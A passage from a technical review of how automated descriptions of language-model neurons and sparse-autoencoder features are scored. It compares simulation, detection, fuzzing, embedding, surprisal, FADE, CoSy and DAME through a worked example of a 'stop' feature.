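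Low purity is a failure of recall, which is surprising for a score biased toward recall. This is probably because Choi and colleagues took their test passages from so near the top of the activation range. They used the 20 top-activating passages for each description, drawn from more than three billion tokens. In that much text, a polysemantic neuron's 20 strongest activations may all belong to one theme, with the other themes starting just below. FADE rates 500 texts, the 50 most strongly activating and 450 from across the range, so it's more likely to include the other themes.

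Puri and colleagues also compared the published descriptions as a whole with their own. Their own descriptions had slightly lower clarity but much higher responsiveness and purity. They attribute the difference to Choi and colleagues' explainer, which had learned from descriptions selected for their simulation scores. But Puri and colleagues generated their descriptions from one part of a text collection and ran the tests on another part of it, whereas Choi and colleagues generated theirs from chats and web pages. Puri and colleagues acknowledge that this may account for some of the gap. A cleaner test would apply FADE to descriptions from a single explainer before and after its training. The comparison between the top tenth and the full sample avoids this problem because all of those descriptions came from one pipeline.

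Choi and colleagues had noticed such errors when they used their descriptions in a tool for investigating the model's behaviour. Some neurons labelled as "bible" neurons were active on text unrelated to the Bible. The team concluded that applications such as steering need precise descriptions and a score that measures precision.

### Training an explainer on its own score

A score is weaker evidence of a description's quality if someone used that score to choose the description. Suppose each candidate's score is its true quality plus an error that is unrelated to quality and averages zero across candidates. Candidates with positive errors are more likely to win, so the winners' scores tend to overstate their quality. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 25 candidates will typically score about two standard deviations above the average. If quality and error contribute equally to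 the variance, on average only half of that lead comes from quality.

Testing descriptions on fresh passages removes the error due to chance, which was small for Choi and colleagues' descriptions. But they drew the fresh passages in the same way as the others and used the same simulator, so any error caused by the method itself would remain. For example, if the test hardly penalises a description for omitting a context condition, it will hardly penalise the omission on fresh passages either.

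Training can then make the error systematic. For the "stop" feature, the broad description and the exact one tie at 1.00 in about 96 per cent of small tests, and both usually score higher than the narrow one. An explainer trained on the highest-scoring descriptions for thousands of such features would learn to name the word but would learn little about getting the context right.

Choi and colleagues selected by score when training their second simulator, training the explainer and choosing which descriptions to publish. The average score of the best candidate rose with the number of candidates along a power law, quickly at first and then more slowly. An untrained explainer would have needed about 150 candidates per neuron to match what the trained one achieved with 50. These results show that the training raised the score, but measuring how much the descriptions improved would require a test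 that played no part in the selection.

The researchers also scored the descriptions with an ordinary prompted simulator. The automated descriptions still beat the human expert's on 65 of the 100 neurons, compared with 75 when the fine-tuned simulator did the scoring, so the advantage isn't just a quirk of the simulator used in training. But the prompted simulator used passages chosen in the same way, so this check could not reveal errors that those passages don't expose.

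### The simulator's share of the score

Transluce has also released a simulator for features of Llama 3.1 8B that scores descriptions by the same correlation. Any simulator can give a correct description a low score by applying it badly. For example, Choi and colleagues' first simulator could not handle descriptions that mention the special markers at the start and end of a chat turn, because it processed these markers as formatting rather than text. They had to add new tokens to the simulator's vocabulary to represent the markers.

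A vague description can get a high simulation score. More than 30 per cent of OpenAI's descriptions contain the phrase "related to", and others follow a general category with a specific case, as in "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". Huang and colleagues point out that this wording leaves unclear whether the neuron should fire on question marks. A simulator can predict a high activation on periods and a middling one on question marks, and its predictions can correlate well with the neuron's activations whether or not the neuron fires on question marks. A high score shows that the simulator's interpretation of the description matches the neuron, but a person searching the descriptions for neurons that respond to question marks may interpret it differently.

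The choice of score can change which explainer prompt looks best. Choi and colleagues found that simulation scores fell when they gave the explainer more worked examples. They suspected that the extra examples made the candidate descriptions less varied, which would matter when only the best one is kept, but scores also fell with a single candidate. Using FADE, Puri and colleagues instead found that average clarity rose from 0.53 to 0.61 and purity from 0.70 to 0.73 as they went from no worked examples to 20.

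The two papers' results also differ on how best to present activations to the explainer. Choi and colleagues got better scores by highlighting the strongly activating tokens than by listing a number for each token. Their simulator had learned from descriptions written with highlighting, so they repeated the comparison with an ordinary prompted simulator, and highlighting still scored higher. Puri and colleagues found a slight, statistically insignificant advantage for numbers. The worked examples and the subject models' features also differed between the papers, so the difference in scoring is only one possible reason for the conflicting results. But a researcher who tunes a pipeline on one score can't know whether a different prompt would have done better on another.

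### Correlation on a representative sample

Correlation can still be a good measure. In their study of human raters, Oikarinen and colleagues treat correlation over all inputs as the right target. They criticise earlier studies for showing raters only the top-activating inputs, which measures only recall.

A little algebra supports them. Let p be the share of passages on which the feature fires, q the share that fits the description, and t the share for which both are true. For yes-or-no predictions, Pearson's correlation is

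r = (t − pq) / √( p(1 − p) × q(1 − q) )

When p and q are both small, this is close to t/√(pq). Precision is t/q and recall is t/p, so

r ≈ √(precision × recall)

The broad "stop" description gets √(0.20 × 1.00) = 0.45 and the narrow one √(1.00 × 0.60) = 0.77, as in the table. Correlation over the whole corpus therefore penalises both kinds of error. The reversed ranking in the small test came from the choice of passages.

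Oikarinen and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate this correlation without labeling every input. They sample an image more often if the neuron's activation and a quick SigLIP estimate of whether the concept is present suggest that the image will affect the correlation. They then weight each sampled image by p(x)/q(x), its probability under uniform sampling divided by its probability under the new scheme. This took about 30 times fewer labels than uniform sampling to reach a similar error. Sampling by activation alone also helped, but less.

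A version for the "stop" feature could use a keyword search as the quick estimate. The researcher would score all 20 passages on which the feature fires, 20 of the 80 other passages with "stop", and 20 of the remaining 9,900. Each passage in the second group would count four times, and each in the third 495 times. With a perfect simulator, the broad description would score 0.45 on these 60 weighted passages, the same as on the whole corpus. A keyword search would not be enough for a description of a theme or tone, but a small model that measures similarity of meaning might replace it.

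With better sampling, the simulator's mistakes lower the score more. Suppose the simulator has the exact description of the "stop" feature but wrongly predicts firing on 1 per cent of the passages where the feature is silent. Over the corpus this produces about 100 false alarms against 20 correct predictions, and the correlation falls from 1.00 to 0.41. The exact description then scores lower than the broad description would with a flawless simulator. In the weighted sample, a single false alarm in the last group would count as 495. Oikarinen and colleagues had the same problem with human raters, who were wrong about 13 per cent of the time, so they combined several ratings of each image with a prior estimate of whether the concept was present.

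Correlation has two weaknesses as a score that would remain even with a perfect sample and a perfect simulator. The first is that it doesn't show which kind of error a description makes. A description with a precision of 0.20 and perfect recall scores 0.45, and so does one with perfect precision and a recall of 0.20. The first description is much better for finding every passage on which a feature fires, while the second is better for predicting firing without false alarms.

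The second weakness is that strong firings affect the score much more than weak ones. Suppose a feature fires with strength 10 on 10 tokens in a large corpus and with strength 2 on 100 others, for an unrelated reason. Perfectly applying a description that covers only the first group gives a correlation of about √(1000/1400) = 0.85 over the whole corpus, but the description's recall is 0.09. Some researchers may want this weighting because they think strong firings matter most to the model, but in Oikarinen and Weng's work on image models, the images that activated a neuron most strongly accounted for very little of its effect on the model's accuracy.

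## Scoring by a language-model judge

Paulo and colleagues ask a language model, the judge, a yes-or-no question about each passage. This method treats weak and strong firings alike, whereas correlation gives strong firings extra weight. Each answer is only two or three tokens long, so testing a description on 200 passages is practical.

### Detection and fuzzing

In detection, the judge receives the description and five passages in shuffled order. It returns a list of five digits, with 1 for each passage that contains the described feature and 0 for each that doesn't. Paulo and colleagues use 100 passages on which the feature fires and 100 silent ones. The score is

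balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of firing passages that get a 1 + share of silent passages that get a 0)

A description's recall is the share of activating passages that the judge labels correctly, and its specificity is the share of non-activating passages that the judge labels correctly. The detection score is the mean of the two, so a judge that guesses at random, or gives every passage the same answer, scores 0.50 on average. For an SAE with about 131,000 features on Gemma 2 9B, the median detection score was 0.74, and the middle half of the descriptions scored between 0.63 and 0.85.

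The prompt also contains worked examples, which can affect how strictly the judge reads a description. In one, the description covers words for American football positions, "specifically the tight end position". The sample answer accepts a passage about a tackle and a guard but rejects one about a defensive end. It's hard to derive both verdicts from the description.

Fuzzing tests the description on individual tokens instead of whole passages. Each passage has some tokens marked with double angle brackets. In some passages the feature fires on the marked tokens, and in others the wrong tokens are marked. The judge returns 1 only if every marked token fits the description, and the score is again balanced accuracy. The median score for the same SAE was 0.76. Paulo and colleagues suggest that using the probability the judge assigns to its answer could improve both scores, because it shows how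 certain the judge is.

### When detection and fuzzing disagree

One feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 9B has a fuzzing score of 0.90 and a detection score of 0.43. Its description begins "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", and the feature fires on the verb in sentences such as "This is needed because Magento". The judge correctly accepted the marked tokens when "is needed" was in brackets. It rejected the same passage without the brackets, and it accepted others on which the feature does not fire. Most English passages contain a linking verb, so the description gives a judge little help in telling which passages activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues conclude that the description is specific enough about the tokens but too vague about the contexts.

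The opposite gap suggests that the description has the right topic but the wrong token. Suppose a feature fires on the comma after a player's name. The description "sports reporting" would pick out many of the right passages, but a judge would have no reason to accept the marked comma as a match.

A description that names a token but leaves out its context produces a gap between the detection and fuzzing scores only if the token is common. If the token occurs in a share c of the silent passages, a perfect judge accepts every firing passage and a share c of the silent ones, so the detection score is 1 − c/2. For a verb form that occurs in 60 per cent of silent passages, this is 0.70, noticeably lower than a high fuzzing score. The word "stop" occurs in only 0.8 per cent of the silent passages in the invented corpus, so the description "the word 'stop'" scores 0.996. Its fuzzing score would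 be high too, unless some of the wrong marks fall on "stop" in phrases like "bus stop". For descriptions of rare words, close agreement between the two scores is therefore little evidence that the context is right.

Wrong marks can also be too easy to spot when they fall on unrelated text. The description "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters", for another layer 8 feature, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. Paulo and colleagues explain that the simulator had to decide which parts of a URL the feature fires on, while the wrong marks in fuzzing most likely fell on text that wasn't a link at all. Putting some wrong marks inside links would make fuzzing also test whether the description identifies the right parts of a URL.

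### Surprisal and embedding scores

Two other scores from Paulo and colleagues don't require the model to give a verdict. Surprisal scoring uses a base model, one trained only to predict text, and measures how much the description helps it to predict a passage. For a passage x and a description z, the information value is

v(x) = log p(x | z) − log p(x | z₀)

where z₀ is the fixed phrase "Various unrelated sentences". A good description should raise the probability of firing passages more than that of silent ones. The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen firing passage has a higher v than a randomly chosen silent one. A useless description gets about 0.50.

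Embedding scoring treats the description as a search query. An embedding model with 400 million parameters turns the query and every passage into vectors, and the cosine similarity between the query and each passage replaces v. The score is again the AUROC. This is the fastest of the methods. A larger embedding model, with 7 billion parameters, gave similar scores.

Paulo and colleagues calculated five scores for the same 800 descriptions of features from four layers of Gemma 2 9B. The table gives the Spearman correlations between the scores, which measure how similarly the scores rank the descriptions.

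| | Detection | Simulation | Embedding | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Detection | | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Simulation | | | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Embedding | | | | 0.79 |

Fuzzing agrees best with simulation, since both depend on finding the right tokens. Detection, embedding and surprisal depend more on finding the right passages, and they agree fairly well with each other. Some of the disagreement comes from weak simulators. In a smaller set of 100 features, replacing Llama 3.1 70B with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the simulator raised the correlation between simulation and detection from 0.31 to 0.38.

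Individual features show why simulation and embedding scores can differ. One description that mentions logical operators and conjunctions scored 0.73 on simulation and 0.43 on embedding. The simulator correctly predicted that the feature would fire on "plus" in a sentence about installation costs, but the sentence as a whole has little to do with conjunctions, so its vector isn't close to the description's. A description about verbs and prepositions of movement scored 0.04 on simulation and 0.74 on embedding, because most of the firing passages mention motion but the simulator predicted firings on the wrong words.

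High correlations don't show that the scores are right. All of the judge-based scores used randomly chosen passages where the feature was inactive, so they can all miss the same errors.

### Firing passages from every level of activation

The choice of firing passages determines which failures of recall the test can find. Paulo and colleagues sort a feature's firing passages by activation, divide them into ten equal groups and draw ten passages from each. As with simulation, the narrow description "'stop' after 'don't'" could get a perfect score if the test used only top-activating passages. Its detection score falls to 0.80 when the test uses all 20 firing passages.

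This sampling also lets researchers compare ways of choosing the explainer's examples. Descriptions written from top-activating passages had median scores of 0.72 for detection and 0.73 for fuzzing, while those written from passages across the ten groups had medians of 0.74 and 0.77. With descriptions from top passages, the judge was better at rejecting passages that don't activate the feature, but its accuracy fell faster on weakly activating ones. Paulo and colleagues point out that a test on only the strongest activations would not have shown this. The embedding score was slightly higher for descriptions from top passages, at 0.70 compared with 0.68 for the others.

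The medians hide large differences between features. One feature fires on "buffer", "buff" and "Buffy". The description written from its top passages covered only buffers and had a detection score of 0.74, while the one written from passages across the whole range of activations scored 0.93. For a feature about food, the top passages led to a clear description that scored 0.89, but passages from the whole range led to one about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54. Testing descriptions on every level of activation is therefore a good default, but it isn't clear that the explainer's examples should always come from every level too.

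### The choice of negatives

The test's silent passages, called negatives, matter even more. In the earlier "stop" example, the feature fires on 20 passages and is silent on 9,980. Of the silent passages, 80 contain "stop" and are hard negatives because they resemble the firing passages. The table gives the average detection score with 20 negatives, assuming the judge applies each description perfectly.

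| Negatives | The word "stop" | "Stop" after "don't" | "Stop" after "don't" or "won't" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 random | 0.996 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 10 random, 10 hard | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 20 hard | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The broad description scores almost the same as the exact one with random negatives, but no better than guessing with hard negatives. Whether the broad or the narrow description scores higher therefore depends on the mixture of negatives the researcher chooses. They tie when about 40 per cent of the negatives contain "stop".

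Adding more random negatives doesn't change this. A larger test is more likely to include a passage with "stop", but one false alarm among 100 negatives lowers the score by only 0.005. Even on the whole corpus, the broad description would score 0.996, because balanced accuracy divides the 80 false alarms by the 9,980 silent passages, while precision compares them with the 20 correct predictions.

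Let p be the share of passages on which the feature fires, R the description's recall, and e the share of silent passages that the description wrongly picks out. Then

precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)e)

For the broad description, p = 0.002, R = 1 and e = 0.008, which again gives a precision of 0.20. If a description gets all 100 random negatives right, e could still be as high as 0.03 (the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence), which would mean a precision of only 0.06 for a feature this rare. A perfect detection score on 100 firing and 100 random silent passages is therefore compatible with a description that is wrong on most of the passages it picks out. The problem is worse for rarer features. If a feature fires on one passage in 10,000, a researcher would need about 30,000 random negatives with no false alarms to conclude that the precision is at least 0.5.

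*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) notes that detection, fuzzing and FADE's scores on natural text penalise descriptions that are too narrow but tolerate slightly broad ones. The paper proposes a structured language for descriptions, in which a pattern for "stop" after "don't" would list the two strings in order, and scores these descriptions on passages where the feature fires and on random passages. This choice of passages partly explains the tolerance, since detection penalises broad descriptions heavily when there are enough hard negatives.

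A researcher can find hard negatives by searching for passages that contain words from the description and keeping only those that don't activate the feature. For a description of a topic or tone, the model used to compute the embedding score could rank passages that don't activate the feature by their similarity to the description. Both methods select for passages that fit the description, so they are well suited to testing its precision.

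Paulo and colleagues suggest using passages from similar features. In an SAE, each feature has a decoder direction, the vector it adds to the reconstruction when it fires. Features with similar directions often have related meanings, and a good description should distinguish its feature from the similar ones. Earlier work they cite found that many current descriptions fail to do this.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* contains a suitable pair of features from an SAE on Pythia-160M, a small language model. One fires on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". Their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74, but in the sample the first fired 316 times, the second 57 times, and both together only 7 times. The description "determiners" fits both features, so it is too broad for either. Random negatives would reveal this too, because determiners are so common, but passages where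 the second feature fires would also test a subtler description of the first. The researcher must first remove the 7 cases where both fired. For some pairs, removing such cases would leave few passages, because in 15.3 per cent of the pairs with similar decoder directions, one feature fired mostly where the other did.

A score on hard negatives doesn't estimate how well a description performs on ordinary text. The broad "stop" description gets 0.50 on hard negatives, the same as a description unrelated to the feature, yet it finds every passage on which the feature fires. Reporting recall, specificity on random negatives and specificity on hard negatives separately is more informative. A description that scores 1.00, 0.99 and 0.00 on these measures names the right word but leaves out the context.

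### Graded ratings: responsiveness and purity

Some passages express a concept only partly, but a yes-or-no question doesn't let the judge say so. In their work on SAE features in Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic had a language model rate how strongly each passage expressed the described concept. Puri and colleagues use a similar procedure in FADE, where the judge rates 15 passages at a time as 0 (concept not expressed), 1 (vaguely or partially expressed) or 2 (clearly present). They instruct the judge to choose the lower rating when in doubt. FADE then discards every passage rated 1 and compares the feature's activations on passages rated 2 with its activations on those rated 0.

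Each passage's activation is the feature's largest absolute activation on any of its tokens. Besides the most strongly activating passages, the sample includes equal numbers from four ranges: the lower half of the activation distribution, the 50th to 75th percentiles, the 75th to 95th, and the top 5 per cent. If the judge finds fewer than 15 concept passages, FADE draws another sample of the same size.

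Responsiveness compares every concept passage with every non-concept passage:

responsiveness = | 2 × (share of pairs in which the concept passage has the higher activation) − 1 |

The score is a rescaled AUROC, |2 × AUROC − 1|, which runs from 0 to 1. Because it uses the absolute value, neurons that represent a concept by negative activation can also score high. The published formula counts only pairs in which the concept passage has the strictly higher activation, so a feature that never activates on the sample would get |0 − 1| = 1, a perfect score. Counting each tie as half a win, as the standard AUROC does, gives 0 instead.

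Purity is the average precision of the feature as a detector of the concept. Sort the passages from highest to lowest activation and lower a threshold through them step by step. At threshold j, let pⱼ be the share of passages at or above the threshold that express the concept, and rⱼ the share of all concept passages that lie at or above it. Then

purity = Σ (rⱼ − rⱼ₋₁) × pⱼ

with r₀ = 0. Suppose the four highest activations belong to a concept passage, a non-concept passage, and two more concept passages, and there are no other concept passages. The precision is 1 at the first concept passage, 2/3 at the second and 3/4 at the third, and each adds a third to r, so purity is (1 + 0.67 + 0.75)/3 = 0.81. The non-concept passage near the top lowers the score. Precision and recall here have FADE's reversed sense.

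Purity can also fall when a description is too broad, but only if the sample includes silent passages that fit the description. These count as concept passages that the feature fails to detect. The next table applies both measures to the "stop" feature, assuming a perfect judge and counting ties as half. Every sample contains all 20 firing passages. The random samples also contain the most likely number of silent passages with "stop", which is none among 20 and about four among 480.

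| Silent passages in the sample | Responsiveness, broad | Responsiveness, narrow | Purity, broad | Purity, narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 random | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 480 random | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| All 9,980 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.60 |

On the whole corpus, both measures score the narrow description much higher than the broad one. In a sample of 500 passages, about the size FADE uses, purity is still higher for the broad description. The 20 passages on which the feature fires make up 4 per cent of that sample but only 0.2 per cent of the corpus, so the other uses of "stop" are heavily underrepresented in the sample.

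These measures work only if hard negatives are mixed with other text. If all 20 silent passages contained "stop", every passage in the sample would fit the broad description. The description's purity would be 1.00 at any threshold, and its responsiveness would be undefined because there would be no non-concept passages to compare.

Puri and colleagues give a real example of this pattern. An SAE feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its description was just "belt". The description scored high on responsiveness and purity, and the error only became clear when a model wrote new texts about belts and the feature did not respond strongly to them. When they compared neurons and SAE features in Gemma 2 2B, they found a cluster of SAE features with this combination of scores. They think the descriptions of these features were close to the right concept but not precise enough.

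### How good the judge has to be

Puri and colleagues tested cheaper judges by comparing their ratings with GPT-4o's on the same passages. GPT-4o gave about 243,000 passages a 0, about 25,000 a 1 and about 20,000 a 2. The table shows how often each cheaper judge matched GPT-4o's rating.

| Judge | GPT-4o rated 0 | GPT-4o rated 1 | GPT-4o rated 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 93.4% | 44.8% | 79.3% |
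| Llama 3.3 70B (compressed to 4 bits) | 88.7% | 31.5% | 92.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.0% | 14.6% | 85.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.4% | 9.9% | 70.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 63.8% | 22.1% | 20.9% |

Puri and colleagues conclude that models smaller than Llama 3.1 8B are probably not good enough for the best results. They worry less about the poor agreement on the middle rating, since FADE discards passages with that rating. However, if a weaker judge gives a 2 to a passage that GPT-4o rated 1, that passage does enter the calculation. A judge that agrees with GPT-4o can also be wrong, because GPT-4o can misread a description too.

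The first column matters most because so many passages belong there. Llama 3.3 70B disagreed with GPT-4o on 11.3 per cent of the 0s, which is about 27,000 passages and more than all of GPT-4o's 2s. Some of these disagreements are minor, since a passage that gets a 1 is only removed. But even a small rate of wrong 2s can lower purity a lot. If a judge uses the exact description of the "stop" feature to score 20 firing and 480 silent passages, and wrongly gives 5 per cent of the silent ones a 2, purity falls from 1.00 to 0.50. The same error rate in detection lowers balanced accuracy only to 0.975. Purity is more sensitive than detection to wrong 2s for the same reason that it is more sensitive to descriptions that are too broad.

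A stronger judge doesn't always produce higher scores. Paulo and colleagues had three models score the same descriptions. The median detection score was 0.70 with Llama 3.1 8B, 0.74 with Llama 3.1 70B and 0.72 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The fuzzing medians were 0.70, 0.76 and 0.76. A judge that applies a faulty description faithfully will give more wrong answers than one that interprets it generously, so the small difference in detection scores between Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet isn't evidence that either is the better judge.

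Boggust and colleagues compared three kinds of description on 520 features of GPT-2, using GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in turn as both explainer and judge. With either model, an explainer prompt based on Paulo and colleagues' method had the highest average on detection, fuzzing, responsiveness and purity. Second and third place swapped on detection, fuzzing and responsiveness, although the paper concluded that the choice of model did not change the ranking. On detection, the structured descriptions averaged 0.81 and those from an OpenAI-style prompt 0.79 with GPT-4o mini, compared with 0.82 and 0.83 with GPT-4o. Because the experiment changed the explainer and the judge together, it can't show which was responsible. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between pipelines are too small to be relied on when the model changes.

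### What yes-or-no scores hide about polysemantic features

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* argues that SAE features should serve as "atomic interpretable units", each standing for a single concept, so that explanations built from them have a clear meaning. It criticises tests in which a judge predicts only whether a feature fires. Its example is a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01 per cent of tokens. If the test passages are a random sample, probably none of them mentions either, so a judge that always answers "does not fire" gets everything right, and the description "Socrates" looks perfect even though it leaves out Los Angeles. A feature that fires almost everywhere has the opposite problem, because there are hardly any passages where it doesn't fire to test it on.

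Paulo and colleagues' version of detection avoids the first problem because the feature fires on half of its test passages. If half of the firings are about Los Angeles, the description "Socrates" has a recall of 0.50 and a detection score of 0.75. The missing concept lowers the score, but 0.75 is also about the median for their descriptions, so a researcher couldn't infer from the score that a second concept is missing. If only a tenth of the firings are about Los Angeles, the score is 0.95. A description that misses the same number of unrelated passages would get the same score. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to read the firing passages that the judge rejected and check whether they share a theme.

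Yes-or-no scores also don't measure how strongly a feature responds to each of its concepts. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* proposes a test called DAME, in which the judge receives the description and three passages, one each from the low, middle and high part of the feature's activation range, and ranks the passages by activation. The score is the share of rankings that are entirely correct, and guessing would give one in six. For 80 synthetic features, the paper compared a correct description with one that swapped the high and middle activations. DAME scored the correct description higher for all 80 features, a method that predicts activation in fixed bands did so for 67, and yes-or-no methods did so for at most 22. Both descriptions have the feature firing on the same inputs, so yes-or-no methods had no information to tell them apart. This matters more to someone who wants to know which of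 a feature's concepts is the main one than to someone who only needs to know when it fires.

The paper then applied DAME to more than 28,000 features from over 600 SAEs and grouped them by dominance, the average share of an SAE's total activation that a feature contributes. The most dominant quarter of features averaged 61.8 per cent correct rankings, and the rest averaged 64.1 per cent. The difference is small and didn't appear in two of the seven SAE designs, but it persisted when the researchers swapped explainers and judges on six SAEs. An average over all features gives a rarely used feature the same weight as one that contributes to nearly every explanation, so it can slightly overstate how well the descriptions fit the features that users encounter most.

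## Scoring with synthetic test data

A judge can rate only existing passages, and a random sample seldom includes the ones that would show that a description is too broad. Synthetic tests create such passages by having a language model, the generator, write new text to fit the description. The researcher then runs the subject model on this text and compares the feature's activations with those on control text. For the description "the word 'stop'", the generator will write about bus stops and stop signs. If the feature does not activate on those sentences, that is evidence that the description is too broad.

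This tests precision, since every generated text is supposed to fit the description. The method needs no judge, but the result still depends on how the generator model interprets the description.

### Three versions of the test

Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, built a version for image models. An image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, draws 50 pictures from the prompt "realistic photo of a close up of" followed by the description. The controls are the validation images of ImageNet or Places365, whichever dataset the subject model learned from. Each image gets one activation, the neuron's average over all positions in the image. Write b for the activations on generated images, a for those on controls, and s for the standard deviation of the controls. The two scores are

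AUC = share of all pairs (a, b) in which b > a

mean activation difference = (b̄ − ā) / s

An AUC of 0.5 means the neuron's activations don't distinguish the two groups. The mean activation difference has no upper limit and measures both how much and how reliably the generated images raise the activation.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) uses a much smaller test for language models. Gemini 1.5 Pro writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five neutral ones that should not. Each sentence's activation is the feature's highest value on any of its tokens. The description passes if the activating sentences have a higher mean activation than the neutral ones. The paper calls this the input-based evaluation and pairs it with a separate test of the feature's effect on the output.

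FADE's clarity score uses natural text as the control. Puri and colleagues send the generator 15 requests, each for a list of texts that vary in style, tone, length and structure, and remove duplicates. The formula has the same form as the one for responsiveness, but with generated texts in place of the passages that a judge picked out:

clarity = | 2 × (share of pairs in which the generated text has the higher activation) − 1 |

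| | CoSy | Input-based test | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 50 images | 5 sentences | Texts from 15 requests |
| Controls | Validation images | 5 neutral sentences from the same generator | About 5.4 million natural sentences |
| Result | AUC and mean activation difference | Pass or fail | 0 to 1 |

Activations on the large control set don't depend on the description, so one run over the corpus serves every feature in the model, and only the generated texts need a new run. Puri and colleagues estimate that a FADE evaluation costs about $0.03 per feature, mostly for computing time on the subject model.

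Clarity is a rescaled AUC, |2 × AUC − 1|, so an AUC of 0.95 in CoSy corresponds to a clarity of 0.90. Because of the absolute value, chance alone produces a score above zero. Boggust and colleagues compute clarity from 50 generated and 50 random texts. With that many texts, an irrelevant description of a neuron that is active on all text would average about 0.09.

Chance matters more in the pass-or-fail version. If a neuron has a different activation on every sentence, an irrelevant description passes about half the time. If an SAE feature doesn't activate on any of the ten sentences, both means are zero and the description fails. Descriptions written from top-activating passages passed for 85.6 per cent of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but for only about 57 per cent of SAE features in one part of Gemma 2 2B. Correcting for chance passes would lower the neuron figure to about 71 per cent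 and halve the gap.

### Natural or generated controls

Puri and colleagues use random natural sentences as controls because asking the generator for text without the concept may influence what it writes. They compare such a request to telling someone not to think about pink elephants. A model told to avoid "stop" might fill its sentences with "continue" and "carry on", or write that something did not stop. Some neurons fire on both a word and its opposite, so these controls could make a good description of such a neuron fail. Random natural sentences are chosen independently of the description. A few will contain the concept by accident, but FADE assumes that concepts are rare in natural text, and a few such sentences hardly change the share of pairs.

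Natural controls also introduce bias, because the generated texts differ from them in more than the concept. A feature that fires on the typical style of a language model would separate the two groups regardless of the description. Length can have the same effect when a text's activation is the maximum over its tokens. Suppose a neuron's activations vary independently from token to token and are unrelated to the description. If the generated texts are twice as long as the controls, the generated text has the higher maximum in two-thirds of pairs, and clarity is |2 × 2/3 − 1| = 0.33. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' controls are less exposed to these biases because both sets of texts come from the same generator.

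A researcher can check for such effects by adding texts generated from another feature's description. These share the style and length but not the concept, so they should score no higher than natural text. Kopf and colleagues did something close to this for 50 output neurons in each of four image classifiers, where the correct description is the name of the class. Synthetic images of the correct class had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, while those of a randomly chosen class had 0.44 to 0.49, so being synthetic did not by itself raise the activations. But a random class is usually very different from the correct one, so this check doesn't show whether CoSy can distinguish similar descriptions, such as "coffee mug" and "cup".

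### The "stop" feature again

The feature fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", which is 20 passages in a corpus of 10,000. Suppose the generator writes 20 texts for "the word 'stop'" and 2 of them happen to contain the negation. Let g be the share of generated texts on which the feature fires, here 0.10, and c the share of controls, here 0.002. If the feature always fires with the same strength and ties count as half, the formula for clarity reduces to

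clarity = | g − c |

which is 0.10 for the broad description. So for a rare feature that fires with one strength, clarity is simply the description's precision on the texts that the generator chose to write. The table compares the three descriptions on all the tests, with the whole corpus as the natural controls and with neutral sentences that never activate the feature.

| Description (invented numbers) | AUC | Mean activation difference | Chance of passing the input-based test | Clarity |
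|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "stop" | 0.55 | 2.2 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| "Stop" after "don't" | 1.00 | 22 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "Stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 1.00 | 22 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Scoring for clarity reveals the error that went undetected with random negatives, where the broad description scored 0.996. The input-based test is more lenient. One hit among five sentences is enough to pass, so a description that is wrong nine times in ten still passes 41 per cent of the time. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that their threshold may oversimplify, but they chose it to compare methods over thousands of features. It is better suited to that purpose than to judging a single description. The test may also favour long descriptions, since Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that a longer and more informative description gives the generator a better chance of including at least one activating token.

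The mean activation difference works poorly for sparse features. Here, a description with a precision of only 0.10 scores 2.2, which would be respectable among the results for image neurons below. The feature's activation is zero on nearly all the controls, so their standard deviation is tiny and any firing looks large by comparison. For a feature that fired on one passage in 10,000, the same description would score about 10. If the feature fires on none of the controls, the score is undefined.

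All of these numbers depend on which texts the generator tends to write. In the corpus, a fifth of the passages with "stop" contain the negation. A generator that matched this rate would write anywhere from 1 to 7 such texts in 20, giving a clarity between 0.05 and 0.35. A generator that often used the phrase "don't stop believing" could raise clarity further. Clarity is therefore a rough estimate for a single feature, even when the average over a thousand features is precise.

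The narrow and exact descriptions tie at 1.00 because the generator never produces "won't stop" from a description that mentions only "don't". Generating more texts the same way won't change this. One remedy is to also request near misses, which are texts that almost fit the description. For the narrow description, these might include "please stop", "don't go" and possibly "won't stop", on which the feature would fire. Boggust and colleagues asked for such a near miss in a study with human participants.

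### Ties and the strict inequality

FADE's printed formula for clarity has the same strict inequality as the one for responsiveness, so it also gives a perfect score to a feature that never fires. When the feature doesn't fire on the controls, the formula gives |2g − 1|, so clarity falls from 1.00 at g = 0 to 0 at g = 0.5, then rises back to 1.00 at g = 1. The broad "stop" description would score 0.80, and a much better one that activated the feature half the time would score 0.

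The published results suggest that FADE's software doesn't work this way. Puri and colleagues report many SAE features with low clarity, and explain that the generated texts failed to activate them strongly. Under the strict formula, features that did not activate on those texts would have had some of the highest scores. But anyone who implements the formula as printed in the paper will get the faulty version, and so could anyone whose library treats ties differently. One can check an implementation, including the released code, by giving it two lists of zeros, for which it should return 0.

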